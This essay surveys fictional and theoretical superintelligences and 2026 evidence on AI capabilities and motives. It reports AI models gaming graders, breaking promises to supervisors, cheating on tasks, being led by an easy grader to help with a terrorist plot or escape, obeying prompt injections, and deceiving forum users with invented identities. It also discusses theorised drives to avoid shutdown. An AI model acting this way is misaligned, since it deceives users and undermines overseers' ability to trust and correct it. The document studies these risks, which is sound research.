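*Think Twice* proposes saving time by running experiments faster, making them smaller, running many at once and choosing them better. It describes a machine that performs 1,536 chemical tests in parallel, and suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. Simulation could then replace experiments wherever tests had confirmed the model. An AI could also copy itself thousands or millions of times to supply the researchers. The essay cites the Second World War as a precedent, when radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers appeared within six years. It estimates the speed-up at three or four times, but calls the figure subjective.

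A small example shows what these replies achieve. Suppose that answering a question takes 100 experiments of a week each. Run one after another, they take almost two years. If none depends on the others, a large enough laboratory can run them all in one week. If they come in ten rounds, each planned from the results of the last, they take ten weeks no matter how many robots or copies are available. A cleverer experimenter might need only three rounds, which would take three weeks. But if each round is a trial that has to follow patients for five years, three rounds take fifteen years.

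Thinking faster doesn't shorten the wait for experimental results. *Think Twice* imagines a mind that runs ten million times faster than ours, for which a one-week experiment would seem to last about 190,000 years.

The last reply is that an AI doesn't need to do physical work itself, because it can pay or persuade people to do it. This is quite plausible, since companies already act through employees. But then the work goes only as fast as the people doing it, and any of them may start asking questions.

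Kelly seems right about the first day and the first week, at least for biology, but his argument is much weaker over ten years. Science that ran even ten times faster would fit a century of progress into that decade.

### Mathematics

If thinkism works anywhere, it should work in mathematics, because a mathematician needs no laboratory and a computer can check the finished proof. In September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of a fluid can break down. The agents proved that a smoothly flowing fluid in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where the solution blows up, in a finite time. Their proof covers the forced version of the problem, in which an outside force pushes on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the problem as one of the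 six Millennium Prize Problems that were still open, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says it had stood for roughly 90 years.

About 10,000 agents worked at once and had the proof about 88 hours after the first one started. If all had run the whole time, that would be roughly a hundred years of agent time. According to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on this problem alone, and putting the proof into a form that a computer could check took another 17 hours. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

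This strongly supports the argument from numbers. Thousands of copies, organised well enough, achieved in days what generations of mathematicians had not. But they had some help. OpenAI began the effort after hearing rumours that somebody else had solved two of the prize problems, and it is easier to commit millions of dollars to a problem when you suspect it can now be solved. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had just found a blowup in the related Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.

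The proof has not made anyone better able to control fluids. The mathematics magazine Plus reassured its readers that planes would not fall out of the sky, because the result doesn't affect the situations in which engineers use the equations.

### Codes

Mathematical discoveries can have much more direct effects in cryptography, where a system's security may rest on a problem that nobody knows how to solve. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found flaws in some of the internet's cryptography while testing models it had not yet released. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. The US National Security Agency called such discoveries a "significant threat", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports.

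Of the four assumed powers, this one has moved furthest from fiction toward fact, but it is still well short of breaking any system at will. The two companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses also do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics. People can therefore replace the vulnerable systems, and the companies withheld their methods to give them time to do so.

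Replacing them is slow. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to spend several years moving their systems to the new standards and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Most organisations have fewer engineers and less reason to hurry. Kelly treated the slowness of the physical world as a limit on superhuman machines. Here it hurts the defenders, because people may need years to remove a flaw that an AI can find by thinking.

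### Prediction

In fiction, a superhuman forecaster is a mind that nobody can surprise. Yudkowsky complained that Vinge's Powers fell short of this. In 2026 the best AI forecasters were about as good as the best human forecasters.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared AI bots with professional forecasters on the site Metaculus. The ten professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still did better than every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored 12 points worse than the professionals, so adding weaker bots to the team didn't help.

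In September, for the first time, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. Much of the bots' success comes from thorough research. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a Telling the Future post by a blogger who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. One such system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

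More diligence will probably make forecasting bots better than any human, but it can't make them close to perfect. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study that found the best human forecasters could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary ones could judge events 60 days ahead. This is a large advantage, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. Even a perfect forecaster would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, and some events depend on accidents or on decisions that nobody has made yet.

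An AI could gain power without perfect foresight, though, if it forecast a little better than the people it bet against. The same article describes a developer of AI forecasters who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market. That return was the sixth-best in the market's history, so it is far from typical, but it is a better guide to what forecasting skill can do than a hypothetical mind that is never surprised.

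### Persuasion

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. The humans included professional canvassers and world championship debaters, who could choose their topics, research them in advance and win bonuses of £1,000. The AI was reliably more persuasive. It was also nearly three times as good as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

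The AI succeeded because it supplied more information, faster, which is a less eerie explanation than the stories would suggest. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, experts who had practised against it could tie with it. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) similarly reports that, in earlier experiments, chatbots arguing for a political candidate were far less persuasive when instructed not to use facts. Some of the claims the other bots presented as facts were untrue.

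The effects in those experiments were large for political campaigning but small compared with what fiction depicts. A short conversation moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale, and about one person in ten changed their voting intention, compared with about one in 25 in the United States. A month later, around half of the persuasive effect remained in a British follow-up and a third in an American one.

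Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, notes that the donations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were fractions of a pound. He guesses that AI is overall somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional in persuasiveness, because he sees much less effect in the world than the experiments suggest. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects it to be harder to influence people in the real world than in an experiment. He distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

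Most persuasion experiments avoid deception for ethical reasons, so they may miss part of the danger. Linch describes an exception, in which researchers in Zurich secretly let an AI argue with users of a Reddit forum. The AI invented identities, including that of a rape victim, and changed minds more often than about 98% of the forum's human users. An AI can also hold a million conversations at once, so it could probably find some people willing to do almost anything, even if it could never persuade a particular guard or president.

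### Waiting on the laboratory

Molecular manufacturing has made the least progress of these powers as of 2026, and medicine suggests some reasons why. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked an AI forecaster about a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. It estimated a 7% chance of halving such infections in the United States by 2040, citing difficult biology, slow trials and the challenge of getting people to use the treatments. This is a single forecast about one project, and it may well underestimate how much AI will improve by then. But a more intelligent drug designer could do little about slow trials or about whether people use the treatments.

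Robots can't yet replace people in laboratories. They still fail at most household tasks, and a laboratory that ran without people would need robots with much better hands.

AI is therefore gaining the abilities that come from thinking, reading and writing well before those that require moving matter around. It already finds mathematical flaws that experts missed and wins short arguments against professionals, and its forecasts are about to become better than the best human ones. But it can't yet make a chip or keep a power station running. A superhuman AI that appeared soon would depend on people for both, so its ability to earn money and persuade people would matter more at first than anything it knew about atoms. It would depend on people less as robots improved. These could be ordinary, full-sized robots, because an AI that can run a factory doesn't need Drexler's assemblers.

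## What these minds are assumed to want

In the game *Eclipse Phase*, superintelligences called the TITANs killed or abducted most of humanity, while another group, the Prometheans, secretly helps the survivors. Both groups are far beyond human understanding, so their intelligence doesn't explain why one caused a catastrophe and the other didn't. To describe what goes wrong, how fast, who causes it and what the remedy is, a writer has to give the machine a motive as well as power.

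A machine can "want" something without having feelings. A chess program "wants" to win only in the sense that it picks moves that tend to lead to a win. Theorists of machine motives mostly use the word in this sense, while novelists usually give their machines feelings too. Most stories rely on one of five motives.

| Motive | Example | How people come to harm | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
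| Hostility | The artificial workers in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), who exterminate their makers | The machines intend it | Don't give them a grievance, or win the war |
| Indifference | Lem's Golem XIV, which refuses to plan wars | People lose a machine they relied on, or are in its way | Make the machine care |
| Misread instructions | Roger Williams's Prime Intellect, which grants wishes | They get what they asked for | Give better instructions |
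| Corruption from outside | The TITANs, after an alien virus infects them | Someone else changes the machine's goals | Better security |
| Goodwill | The Minds of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels | Mostly they don't, but they depend on the machines | Build such machines on purpose |

Victims can't always tell which motive a machine mind has. In Eclipse Phase, the TITANs never issued an ultimatum or explained themselves. People inferred hatred from their tactics, which included turning humans into monsters and sending waves of drones to cut off heads. Eclipse Phase calls them a "blank canvas" for humanity's worst fears and warns that much of what people believe about them is wrong.

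### What went wrong with the TITANs

American government agencies and private companies built the Total Information Tactical Awareness Network to help the security services keep authoritarian control of the country. It searched medical records, financial reports, news and people's internet queries for threats at home and abroad. It consisted of linked neural networks, each with its own area of interest. Their programmers hardwired them to improve themselves, protect themselves and overcome opposition.

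Most AGIs in the setting grow up among people and absorb human values, but the TITANs were not raised this way and were programmed from the start to take sides. They outgrew their makers and pursued their own agenda for a time, then found an alien probe and were infected with the exsurgent virus. According to Eclipse Phase's *The ETI*, the ancient civilisation behind the virus was responsible for corrupting the TITANs, and through them for the war.

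When Eclipse Phase contrasts the Prometheans with the TITANs, it says the Prometheans' designers meant them to think of themselves as part of transhumanity, the game's word for humans in all their altered forms, and to work for all of it. The game's *The Prometheans* is vaguer. It describes their origins as varied and sometimes unknown, and their shared trait as being "at least moderately friendly". Even some of the people they help don't fully trust them.

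The two groups differ in design, upbringing and infection all at once, so comparing them doesn't isolate what makes a superintelligence dangerous. The timing suggests the virus, because the TITANs seem to have been improving themselves in secret for years before the war, and according to the game everything changed when they found the probe. But the virus infected machines that could already wage war and had a built-in drive to overcome opposition, and it might have done much less damage with a machine that ran hospitals.

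A TITAN without the virus, or a Promethean with it, would help separate the causes. The game's optional rumours come close to offering both. In one, some TITANs escaped infection or cured themselves, and may have joined the resistance. In another, the TITANs infected other superintelligences and absorbed them. If the gamemaster makes the first rumour true, bad design and a bad upbringing weren't enough to cause the war. If the second is true, a superintelligence doesn't have to be a TITAN to be turned against people. The official material leaves both open, so each gamemaster can decide whether to blame a surveillance state, careless programmers or aliens.

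### Minds built to enjoy themselves

The Culture is a galactic civilisation of about thirty trillion people in a series of novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. Its most powerful members are the Minds, AIs that run its starships and many of its artificial worlds. In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks writes that other AIs design such machines within very broad limits. He says these machines want to live and to experience and understand things, and that they find their own thinking rewarding.

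None of these desires involves helping humans. Banks thought it quite possible that real AIs would refuse to have anything to do with their makers. He supposed that they might equally well agree to further the aims of the civilisation they came from, and that their designers might be able to encourage this. Curiosity alone wouldn't be enough, because a curious mind may harm what it studies, as a biologist fascinated by frogs may dissect them rather than protect them.

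Banks also asked why an AI would fill the universe with copies of itself. Someone could build a machine that did so, but he thought any self-respecting AI would find the idea mad and, worse, boring, because a universe full of copies would leave it nothing new to understand. The argument is attractive but works only for a mind that already wants to understand things. A machine that wanted only copies wouldn't miss the variety. Banks half admits this, since such machines occasionally appear in his galaxy, probably by accident, and other AIs have to alter these machines' software.

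The Culture also has a few AIs whose personalities go wrong. It offers them a choice of cooperative redesign, a more limited role or restricted exile. This works because a faulty AI is surrounded by others at least as capable, which wouldn't be true of the first superintelligence on a planet.

It can also be unclear who is in charge, even when the machines mean well. Every citizen of the Culture, human or machine, has one vote, but The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes the Minds as governing the worlds where people live. Banks himself describes the humans aboard a starship as somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites.

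### A machine that does as it is told

In Williams's novel, written in 1994, a programmer called Lawrence builds Prime Intellect, a computer that follows Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. In order of priority, a robot must not injure a human or allow one to come to harm through inaction, must obey humans, and must protect itself. Prime Intellect learns to rewrite physical reality with the help of experimental chips that send signals faster than light.

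Up to that point, the clause about inaction required very little of Prime Intellect, because it couldn't prevent most deaths. Once it can prevent them all, the clause obliges it to. It remakes the world as a kind of simulation in which nobody dies and people can have almost anything they ask for. The laws haven't changed, but they now produce a very different result because the machine obeying them is far more powerful.

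Many people are miserable in the new world of *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*. In an afterword, Williams explains that his characters have reached a point where they can't grow in any direction that interests them. He had seen something similar in casinos, among card counters so skilled that they were bored while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. Lawrence can see that something is wrong but can't change the machine, a situation Williams calls a "Second Law lock-out".

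Williams blames Lawrence, who designed Prime Intellect, because the three laws he gave it don't distinguish goals for a particular job from "supergoals", which define what the machine is for. Prime Intellect has no ethics beyond satisfying people's immediate desires. Williams thought this might be adequate for a machine built to pass as human in conversation, but not for one with godlike power. He also notes that Lawrence had a chance to stop the machine and let it go ahead.

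Prime Intellect interprets its instructions correctly, but the instructions are bad. Williams suggests that its apparent breakdown at the end of the book could be a sign of progress, if it has learned that people don't reliably know what they need.

He thought a kind machine could still be dangerous. In his short story *Passages in the Void*, the machines are completely friendly, but their knowledge and control are limited, and one unlucky mistake wipes out the human race. He concluded that a machine's ethics should include managing risk, because a more powerful machine can do more damage by mistake.

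### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Williams's talk of supergoals reflects ideas from Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). A few years earlier, Yudkowsky had not thought a superintelligence would need anyone to give it the right goals.

He described his old view in a series of autobiographical posts on Overcoming Bias in 2008. In the late 1990s he had reasoned that either some things are truly right or nothing is. If some things are right, a superintelligence could work out what they are more reliably than any human, and would do them. If nothing is right, building a superintelligence can't be wrong. Either way, there was little to do except build one as soon as possible, which helps explain the hurry in *The Plan to Singularity*.

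By 2008 he thought the mistake was to assume that any mind that understood what is right would be motivated to do it. A machine might fully understand that humans consider torture wrong, and why, without this affecting what it does.

He changed his mind gradually. In 2000 he started to think about the case in which no universal purpose exists but people still care what happens to them. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he recalled that he first treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan in case life turned out to be meaningless. He did not yet admit that his earlier argument was wrong. But working on the plan made him think about AI motives in technical detail, and having a fallback made it easier to give up his original position. Later he came to think of a superintelligence as an extremely powerful process for steering the future, and he found no reason for such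 a process to steer towards anything good.

*Creating Friendly AI* proposes giving the AI one top-level goal, friendliness to humans, and making every other goal serve it. The AI would protect itself only because it could do more good if it continued to exist. Yudkowsky thought that evolution made humans selfish, and that a machine needn't be selfish unless someone builds it that way.

He also wanted the AI to treat its programmers' description of friendliness as possibly flawed evidence of what they meant. Lawrence's machine lacked this feature. If the laws define what Prime Intellect should do, it can't discover that the laws are wrong. An AI that treats its stated goals as possibly mistaken has a reason to let its programmers correct them. But the programmers must first get the AI to treat its goals this way, and a mistake at that step might prevent them from correcting any others.

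### Goals and intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. A superintelligence could devote itself to counting grains of sand or making paperclips. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build one with a simple goal like these than one with human values, because human values are much harder to specify.

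Nick Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. These skills don't determine which ends a mind pursues, and they can serve harmful ends as well as good ones.

We may be able to predict some of what a superintelligence would do even without knowing its goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that very different goals lead to some of the same behaviour. A robot that cares only about winning at chess, for example, has reason to avoid being switched off, to acquire more computers and to stop anyone from changing its goal, because each of these helps it win more games. Omohundro expected sufficiently advanced systems to show such drives even if nobody programmed them in, unless their designers took care to counteract them.

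Bostrom listed five things that would help with most final goals: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. He called this idea instrumental convergence.

A simple example shows why most possible goals would favour staying switched on. An AI can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If we pick its goal by ranking all ten outcomes at random, being switched off comes top one time in ten, and with 999 alternatives, one time in a thousand. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved more general results of this kind for idealised agents that plan perfectly.

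The TITANs have several of Bostrom's convergent goals, but in the game a military programmer gave them those goals. Omohundro's robot would develop much the same goals without anyone programming them in. If Omohundro is right, a network built to schedule trains might also come to protect itself and overcome opposition, and leaving those drives out of the Prometheans wouldn't be enough to make them safe.

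### Arguments against both claims

Some philosophers think, as the young Yudkowsky did, that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom's definition of intelligence avoids the dispute by leaving out moral insight, but Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* that this creates a new problem. The argument that superintelligence will overtake us assumes human-like general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them, while the argument that it could have any goal assumes only skill at finding means to ends. The two arguments may therefore not apply to the same machine.

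In Lem's Golem XIV, a machine outgrows the military purpose for which the Americans built it. But a machine can reflect on its goals without improving them by our standards, because it has to judge any change by some standard, usually the other things it already wants. It also seems that a machine able to out-plan everyone would be a serious threat whether or not it ever asked itself why it wanted paperclips.

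A more damaging objection is that the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Companies try to build AI products that people will pay for, and they train them on an enormous amount of human writing. The resulting minds will probably be much closer to us than minds with goals drawn at random from all possible goals. How close is an engineering question outside the scope of the thesis.

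Instrumental convergence has similar limits. An AI that has to book a flight by noon gains nothing by trying to conquer the world, which would take too long. The drives matter more when a goal is larger and takes longer to achieve. Something can also be useful without being worth pursuing. Most people would find a billion dollars useful, but few rob banks, partly because they expect to be caught and partly because they care about other things. An AI with rivals of similar strength might do better by trading with them than by fighting them.

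These objections weaken the theory as a prediction about every AI. They are less reassuring about AI agents with large, open-ended projects, which companies have good commercial reasons to build.

### What the models of 2026 are learning

Unlike Prime Intellect, whose goals Lawrence wrote in code, today's AI models get much of their behaviour from reinforcement learning. A grader, often a program, scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. But a model can get a high score either by doing what its developers intended or by working out what the grader will accept, and the two look the same as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

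In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

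They ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In separate tests of coding style, the model also followed the grader's preference more often as training went on, but its choices between two other authorities, such as users and the company, changed comparatively little.

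The researchers needed the false documents because models recognise tests. When the prompt simply stated a conflict between the grader and the users, GPT-5.5 took it for a test and sided with the users.

The public never used these versions of o3, and other models may not develop in the same way. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. It isn't clear whether the difference in results comes from the amount of training, the tasks or the model.

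One plausible explanation of why reward-seeking might spread is that more varied training favours it, as *Physics of RL* suggests using a mathematical toy model. Suppose a model trains on a hundred kinds of task. A trick that works on only one of them gets reinforced in one task out of a hundred, but asking "what will the grader reward?" may help with all of them. With enough variety, this habit can become dominant even if it is rare at first. This would be awkward for AI companies, because varied training is also how they make models generally useful. A toy model can't show that this happens in practice, but Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common in real models.

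Cheating is easier to observe than motives. Gray Swan, a security startup, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including the share of runs in which AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, so the rate can differ greatly between models from the same company.

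Rates also depend on the test. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 was the most honest model on the non-profit Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, with a rate of 11%. Gray Swan's figure for the same model is 4.1%.

According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents get many chances to cheat in a day's work. An agent that cheats at 0.8% of its opportunities, independently each time, has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred opportunities. At 4.1%, the chance is over 98%.

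Astra's low score may reflect companies' efforts to train their models not to cheat. A very capable model may also be better at noticing that someone is testing it. The score therefore doesn't establish that more capable models are naturally more honest, which is what the young Yudkowsky would have expected.

### How the models compare with the stories

A reward-seeking model has often read its instructions correctly, even when it seems to have misread them. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that a grader was rewarding even ones. The o3 version noticed the conflict and went with the grader. Prime Intellect, by contrast, sincerely tries to do what people ask. Better-worded instructions might have helped Lawrence, but they wouldn't help a user whose wishes the model has decided to disregard.

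Indifference is a closer match. A model that works for the score considers the user's purpose only when the grader checks for it. Its developers may also be unable to know how it will behave without a grader. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values the score for itself from one that pursues it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining. The second model would be acting on one of Bostrom's convergent drives, but their test can't distinguish it from the first.

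A 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues produced something resembling hostility. They trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it became unpleasant on other subjects too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it suggested theft and violence as ways to make money and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure. No one had given it a grievance. It seems to have learned a villainous character from one bad habit, perhaps partly because its training data contains many villains.

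Real AI systems can also be corrupted from outside. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and an AI agent that reads it may obey them. In Gray Swan's tests, which allowed up to 15 attacks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%, according to iAfrica. Unlike the alien exsurgent virus, a prompt injection usually changes what an agent does on one task without changing its underlying dispositions.

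Some evidence suggests that upbringing can produce goodwill, or at least good behaviour. OpenAI researchers added a small share of realistic conversations to a model's training to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for people's well-being. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and cheating, and that hostile prompts had far less effect on it. The improvement spread to subjects the training had not covered, much as the bad habits had in Evans's experiment. But a reward-seeking model could also score well on such tests if it recognised them and knew which answers the graders preferred.

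In August 2026 Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst tasks they could find, many of them flawed in ways that rewarded cheating. It cheated readily, but it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. According to Astral Codex Ten, the researchers could get it to do both by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader easy to see.

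## People who become machine minds

The TITANs and Prime Intellect began as software, so somebody had to give them their goals. In the second route to a posthuman AI, a person becomes a machine mind. Much of the appeal of this route is that nobody has to write human values into a program that used to be human.

### From a brain to a program

The best-known description of uploading comes from *Mind Children* (1988) by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. A robot surgeon opens your skull while you are awake. It scans a thin layer of brain, writes a program that imitates those cells, and gives you a button that switches between the cells and the program. When you can't feel any difference, the surgeon connects the program permanently and removes the layer. It repeats this until your skull is empty, then connects your mind to a new body. Moravec also imagined a slower version,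 in which a computer taps the nerves joining the two halves of the brain, learns to imitate what passes between them, and takes over more and more as the brain ages.

In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), Moravec estimated that emulating a whole brain would take a million personal computers. Computing power was growing a thousandfold every twenty years, so a single personal computer should have been able to do it within about forty years. Hardware that powerful arrived sooner, since one of today's AI chips performs more operations per second than a million personal computers did in 1995.

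Nobody has uploaded a person, because scanning a brain has turned out to be much harder than the computing. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. Even a complete wiring diagram leaves out much of how each cell behaves, which Moravec's surgeon would have to measure during the operation.

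Brain–computer links would leave the brain in place and add to it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge thought that even 100 bits a second would greatly help people disabled by a stroke. A link to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but only if engineers knew the nerve's fine structure and could precisely place an enormous web of electrodes. Adding a fast channel without giving up an existing one would be harder still. Vinge suggested building the connections while an embryo's brain was developing, starting with animals.

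A third option is to enlarge the brain biologically. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, expects people to rewrite their own genes with the help of AI and use the intelligence they gain to plan the next rewrite. As an example of how this could go wrong, he cites mice that were given extra copies of a gene involved in learning. They learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. Adding another gene to dull the pain might have side effects of its own.

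### Is it easier to improve people?

Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building a mind from nothing, partly because it wouldn't require finding out first what a mind is. He also mentioned a speculation that life began as an add-on to growing crystals, which were more primitive.

So far, AI built from scratch is well ahead. Vinge assumed that engineers would have to understand minds before they could build one, but AI companies have managed without that understanding. Experiments on people are also slow. A programmer can test a change to a training program in hours, whereas Pearce points out that long-term trials of genetic enhancement would take decades. In the toy equation, p might be just as high for an improving human as for an improving program, but k would be tiny.

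Vinge also proposed less drastic projects, such as letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998, and in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an open contest that included grandmasters who also used computers. For some years a human and a computer together were stronger than either alone. Chess programs then improved so much that a human partner now adds very little. If the same happens in other kinds of thinking, amplified humans may be a short stage.

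Vinge hoped this route would also be safer, but admitted he couldn't show that it was. One of his early readers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind designed from scratch might be kinder than one that grew out of ours. Pearce agrees about the danger, but he thinks unmodified human nature, armed with modern weapons, is a greater threat than a runaway AI, and that people should therefore edit out their aggression.

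An upload would come with human values, but these include ambition, jealousy and loyalty to one's own side. That weakens the case for starting with a person, as do the many historical examples of people abusing unchecked power.

### Children or larger selves

Moravec was not troubled by the thought that machines would replace us. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) predicted that machines would reach the human level by 2040 and surpass it by 2050. According to The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), he expected humanity to enjoy a long, idyllic retirement while robots did all the work. Later the robots would supplant us, and many people would choose to upload themselves and become what he called "ex humans".

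He thought we should welcome this because the machines would be "children of our minds". They would grow from us, learn our skills and share our goals and values, and parents want their children to go further than they did.

The comparison of robots to children depends almost entirely on the claim about shared values. Human children resemble their parents partly because they inherit a human brain, with its need for affection and capacity for guilt, whereas a robot inherits only what its makers manage to build or train into it. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, a robot could learn all our skills and care about nothing that we care about, in which case it would be misleading to call it our child.

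Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expected people to become the superintelligence themselves. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecast that tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels would connect neurons to computers, and he dated the singularity to 2045. Marszalski (2021), in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*, quotes his hope of getting beyond the brain's "mere hundred trillion extremely slow connections".

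In Kurzweil's version no new being takes over, but somebody still has to build a machine with human values. Suppose the artificial part of your mind starts out equal to the biological part and doubles every year. After ten years the biological part does about a thousandth of the thinking, so whether the whole mind still wants what you wanted depends on how the artificial part works.

### What an ascension leaves behind

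In Orion's Arm, minds that pass a barrier often keep little of themselves except their memories. Passing a barrier is called ascension, though some of the setting's inhabitants would rather call it reincarnation. Goals that were crucial to the old mind may become unstable or irrelevant to the new one. Beings that want to preserve their identity are wary of ascending, even though the procedure is now well understood.

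The AI called GAIA is an exception because it kept its purpose through an ascension, thanks to its single-mindedness and perhaps some luck. This turned out badly for Earth's other inhabitants, so a mind that keeps its goals isn't necessarily safer than one that loses them.

A selection effect may also give godlike power to minds poorly suited to it. A mind with Omohundro's drive to protect its goals would refuse to ascend if it expected to lose them. The minds that did ascend would tend to be those that cared least about staying the same, or that feared rivals would ascend first.

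In Orion's Arm, former humans are common at the lowest superhuman level, which includes well over a trillion minds of biological origin and about ten trillion that began as AIs. Those of biological origin can be among the most disturbing. They may seem normal for a long time and then do something that makes no sense to anyone else. Many of them own less intelligent beings, and how they treat these beings varies with the owner's personality.

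A mind's origin matters less at higher levels. Scholars in the setting have found that human-derived minds and one type of AI become equivalent at the second level, though two closely related types of AI apparently don't. By the fifth level, according to Orion's Arm's *Fifth Toposophic*, an AI and a former non-AI are no longer distinct. This undermines the main argument for the human route. If a person and a program both end up as the same kind of mind, starting with a person makes the early stage friendlier, but not necessarily the godlike mind that results.

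### An economy without people

*Accelerando* (2005), by the British novelist Charles Stross, follows one family through a century of accelerating change. By the 2070s, capitalism and Hong Kong's trading empire have collapsed, and Economics 2.0, a set of methods for allocating resources, has replaced both. Vast new minds invented it, and the companies and group minds that adopt it trade with each other far more efficiently than any market could. Each new member makes joining more attractive to those outside. Amber, who rules a small state near Jupiter, joins late, and her state becomes a poor backwater.

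Marszalski quotes a passage in which Amber's son Sirhan says people can't simply retrain for Economics 2.0, comparing it to retraining as a seagull. A human can take full advantage of the system only with extensions that replace the "narrative chain of consciousness" with a log of bids and requests. The result is efficient and flexible, but Sirhan doesn't think it is a conscious human being in any recognisable sense.

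Stross's refugees are not poor by our standards. *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, a forum post that reproduces many of the novel's news bulletins, includes a guide for new arrivals on Saturn, where food, housing and monster trucks are free. The guide warns them that their neighbours are vastly richer, and that joining those neighbours takes "dehumanizing cognitive surgery". Meanwhile the Vile Offspring, posthumans who are less openly hostile than earlier generations but much more alien, have taken apart most of the inner planets to make computers and will take apart Earth next.

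In economic theory, people who are worse at everything can still gain from trade by specialising in whatever they are least bad at, as long as the stronger side respects property. But the Vile Offspring could use the matter in the refugees' bodies and planets for something else, and trade can't protect the refugees if taking that matter is easier than trading.

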